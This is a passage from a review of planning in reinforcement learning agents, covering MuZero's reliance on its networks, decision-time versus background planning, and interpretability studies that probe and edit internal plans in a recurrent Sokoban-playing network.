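The gain from search also depends on the accuracy of the networks that guide it. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level before going deeper, ignores the policy prior and takes the action with the highest value. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, even with the exact simulator. In their version of Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations try each action once and compare the resulting values. The agent did far worse this way than by following its policy network. Breadth-first search failed because value estimates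 are least reliable after actions the agent seldom takes, as Hallak and colleagues found in Atari.

This dependence limits what search can do in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained MiniPacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search raised the score very slightly up to 125 simulations and then lowered it. With the exact simulator, search helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but the score levelled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the new mazes. The score also began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The simulator was exact, so this drop must have come from errors in the policy and value networks.

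### Decision-time or background planning

Using search results as training targets is a form of background planning. Alver and Precup asked when background planning does better than planning before each move, called decision-time planning. They first considered small problems where values and models are stored in tables. Their decision-time planner simulates a fixed policy after each possible action and takes the best action, which improves the policy by one step. Their background planner is a version of Dyna that plans until its values stop changing, so it follows the policy that is optimal in the model.

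The background planner's policy is always at least as good as the decision-time planner's when both are evaluated in the model. If the two policies rank the same way in the real environment, background planning is at least as good there too. If the ranking is reversed, decision-time planning is at least as good, because it relies less on the model. In a grid world, Alver and Precup moved the model's goal step by step from a wrong position to the right one. Decision-time planning performed better with the bad models and background planning with the good ones.

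With neural networks, the advantage of background planning disappeared. Alver and Precup compared the two kinds of planning in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, walls and lava. Their decision-time agent trained its value network only on real experience. The background agent also trained on steps simulated by its model, which slowed its learning. When it trained on simulated steps alone, it sometimes never reached the best policy. The decision-time agent performed only slightly worse when its search unrolled the model for 15 steps instead of one, and in general it did as well as the background agent or better.

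The decision-time agent also coped better with change. When the task changed, the background agent's model kept generating experience of the old task until it adapted. On test grids that neither agent had seen, the decision-time agent scored significantly higher at every difficulty.

This result looks more favourable to search in new situations than Hamrick and colleagues' maze results. But Hamrick and colleagues compared the same trained agent with and without search, while Alver and Precup compared two agents whose value networks had learned from different data. Part of the decision-time agent's lead may therefore come from cleaner training data. The MiniGrid tasks are also simple, so a few accurate imagined steps may be enough to do well on them.

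### Planning without a search procedure

These comparisons assume that a policy network on its own does not look ahead. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind questioned this assumption in *An investigation of model-free planning*. Their agent learns from rewards alone by an actor-critic method, without a model or search. Its network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the game board. The best version runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move, and the memory carries over from one move to the next.

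The main test was Sokoban with four boxes and four targets on a 10 by 10 board. After 20 million steps, the DRC solved 80 per cent of unseen levels, compared with 14 per cent for a large feedforward ResNet. After a billion steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent and the ResNet 96 per cent, while ATreeC reached 57 per cent. The DRC also learned Boxworld, a puzzle with keys and locked boxes, faster than the best ResNet.

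Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by behaviour. They expected an agent that plans to generalise well, to learn from little data and to make use of extra thinking time. The DRC did all three:

- After training on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one pass per move, the difference was 33.5 points.
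- With seven boxes instead of four, the large version lost 3.5 per cent of its performance and the small version 18.5 per cent.
- When the agent had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout gained nothing from the extra steps.

Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent of them in 10 hours, while the best DRC without search solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes.

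### Reading plans inside the network

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the DRC plans. A large set of good rules of thumb might generalise just as well, and the extra steps might merely give the memory time to settle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the internals of a DRC that plays Sokoban. It defines planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does.

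Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted from which side the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, yet it was far more accurate than a probe given the board itself. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

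Bush and colleagues then made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes. The routes became steadily better predictions of what the agent went on to do. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network replaced a route that could not work with a longer one.

To test whether the routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They edited the network's memory so that it marked the short path as unused and the first step of the long path as planned. They counted the edit as a success if the agent solved the level by the long path.

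| Edited layer | Agent takes the long path | Agent pushes the box along the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Random edits of similar size, all layers | 28–34% | 4–32% |

The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the benefit from thinking time. Bush and colleagues tested the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Extra thinking steps reliably helped only once the probes could decode the plan well.

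Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a DRC of the same design on much harder levels. Their box probe predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Edits to the planned box direction had the intended effect 49 per cent of the time on average, and in 82.5 per cent of cases at least one of the possible new directions worked. Edits to the agent's own route scored only 7 and 21 per cent on the same two measures. So the near-perfect control over the agent's route in Bush and colleagues' levels does not carry over to ordinary levels, where the plan seems to consist mainly of box moves.

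Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. Without this extra time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on the levels that it solved only with the extra time. The agent also gained thinking time on its own by sometimes walking in circles before a move it could not undo, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these detours than at other times.

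Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no value for each plan inside the network, and the benefit of thinking time on a level was unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm needed to examine to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search.

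Later work by the same group points the other way. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the computation to individual weights. Of the network's 96 memory channels, 59 store future moves. In one such channel, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right. Wiping the 59 channels' memory between steps cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent.

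The weights between the channels extend a planned move to the square where it leads, so they contain part of a transition model, although no loss term trained the network to learn one. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it. When two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Four other separately trained networks showed the same mechanisms. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level.

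The network thus holds several partial plans and selects among them, which is much of what the 2024 definition of search required, but it does not compare them by predicted return. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, yet the numbers along a route do not reflect its length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects a box to its target first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

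### What "reactive" means

The DRC would normally count as reactive because it has no separate model or search procedure, but it works out part of what will follow. The term "reactive" therefore reliably describes how an agent is built, but not what its network computes.

A reactive agent's score includes any lookahead that its network has learned, so comparing it with a searching agent measures what explicit search adds to that lookahead. Networks without recurrent layers may also learn to plan, as Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet. Extra thinking time cannot reveal such planning, because a feedforward network always gives the same output for the same input. Detecting it requires probing and editing the network's activations.

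The same applies to agents that search. In Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban agent, the dynamics function was a DRC, so each imagined step may already have included some planning. That could be one reason a tree of depth two was nearly enough. MuZero's policy network may likewise have learned to compute plans, or it may only reproduce the results of past searches. No experiment has distinguished between these possibilities.

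The evidence for internal planning comes mainly from Sokoban, which suits it because nothing is random, each move changes only neighbouring squares, and the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in MiniPacman too, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment. The internal planner also stops benefiting from extra thinking time much sooner than an explicit search does. In Sokoban, the DRC's success rate began to drop slightly after 16 extra steps, whereas MuZero's Go agent was still improving with a hundred times the thinking time it had in training.
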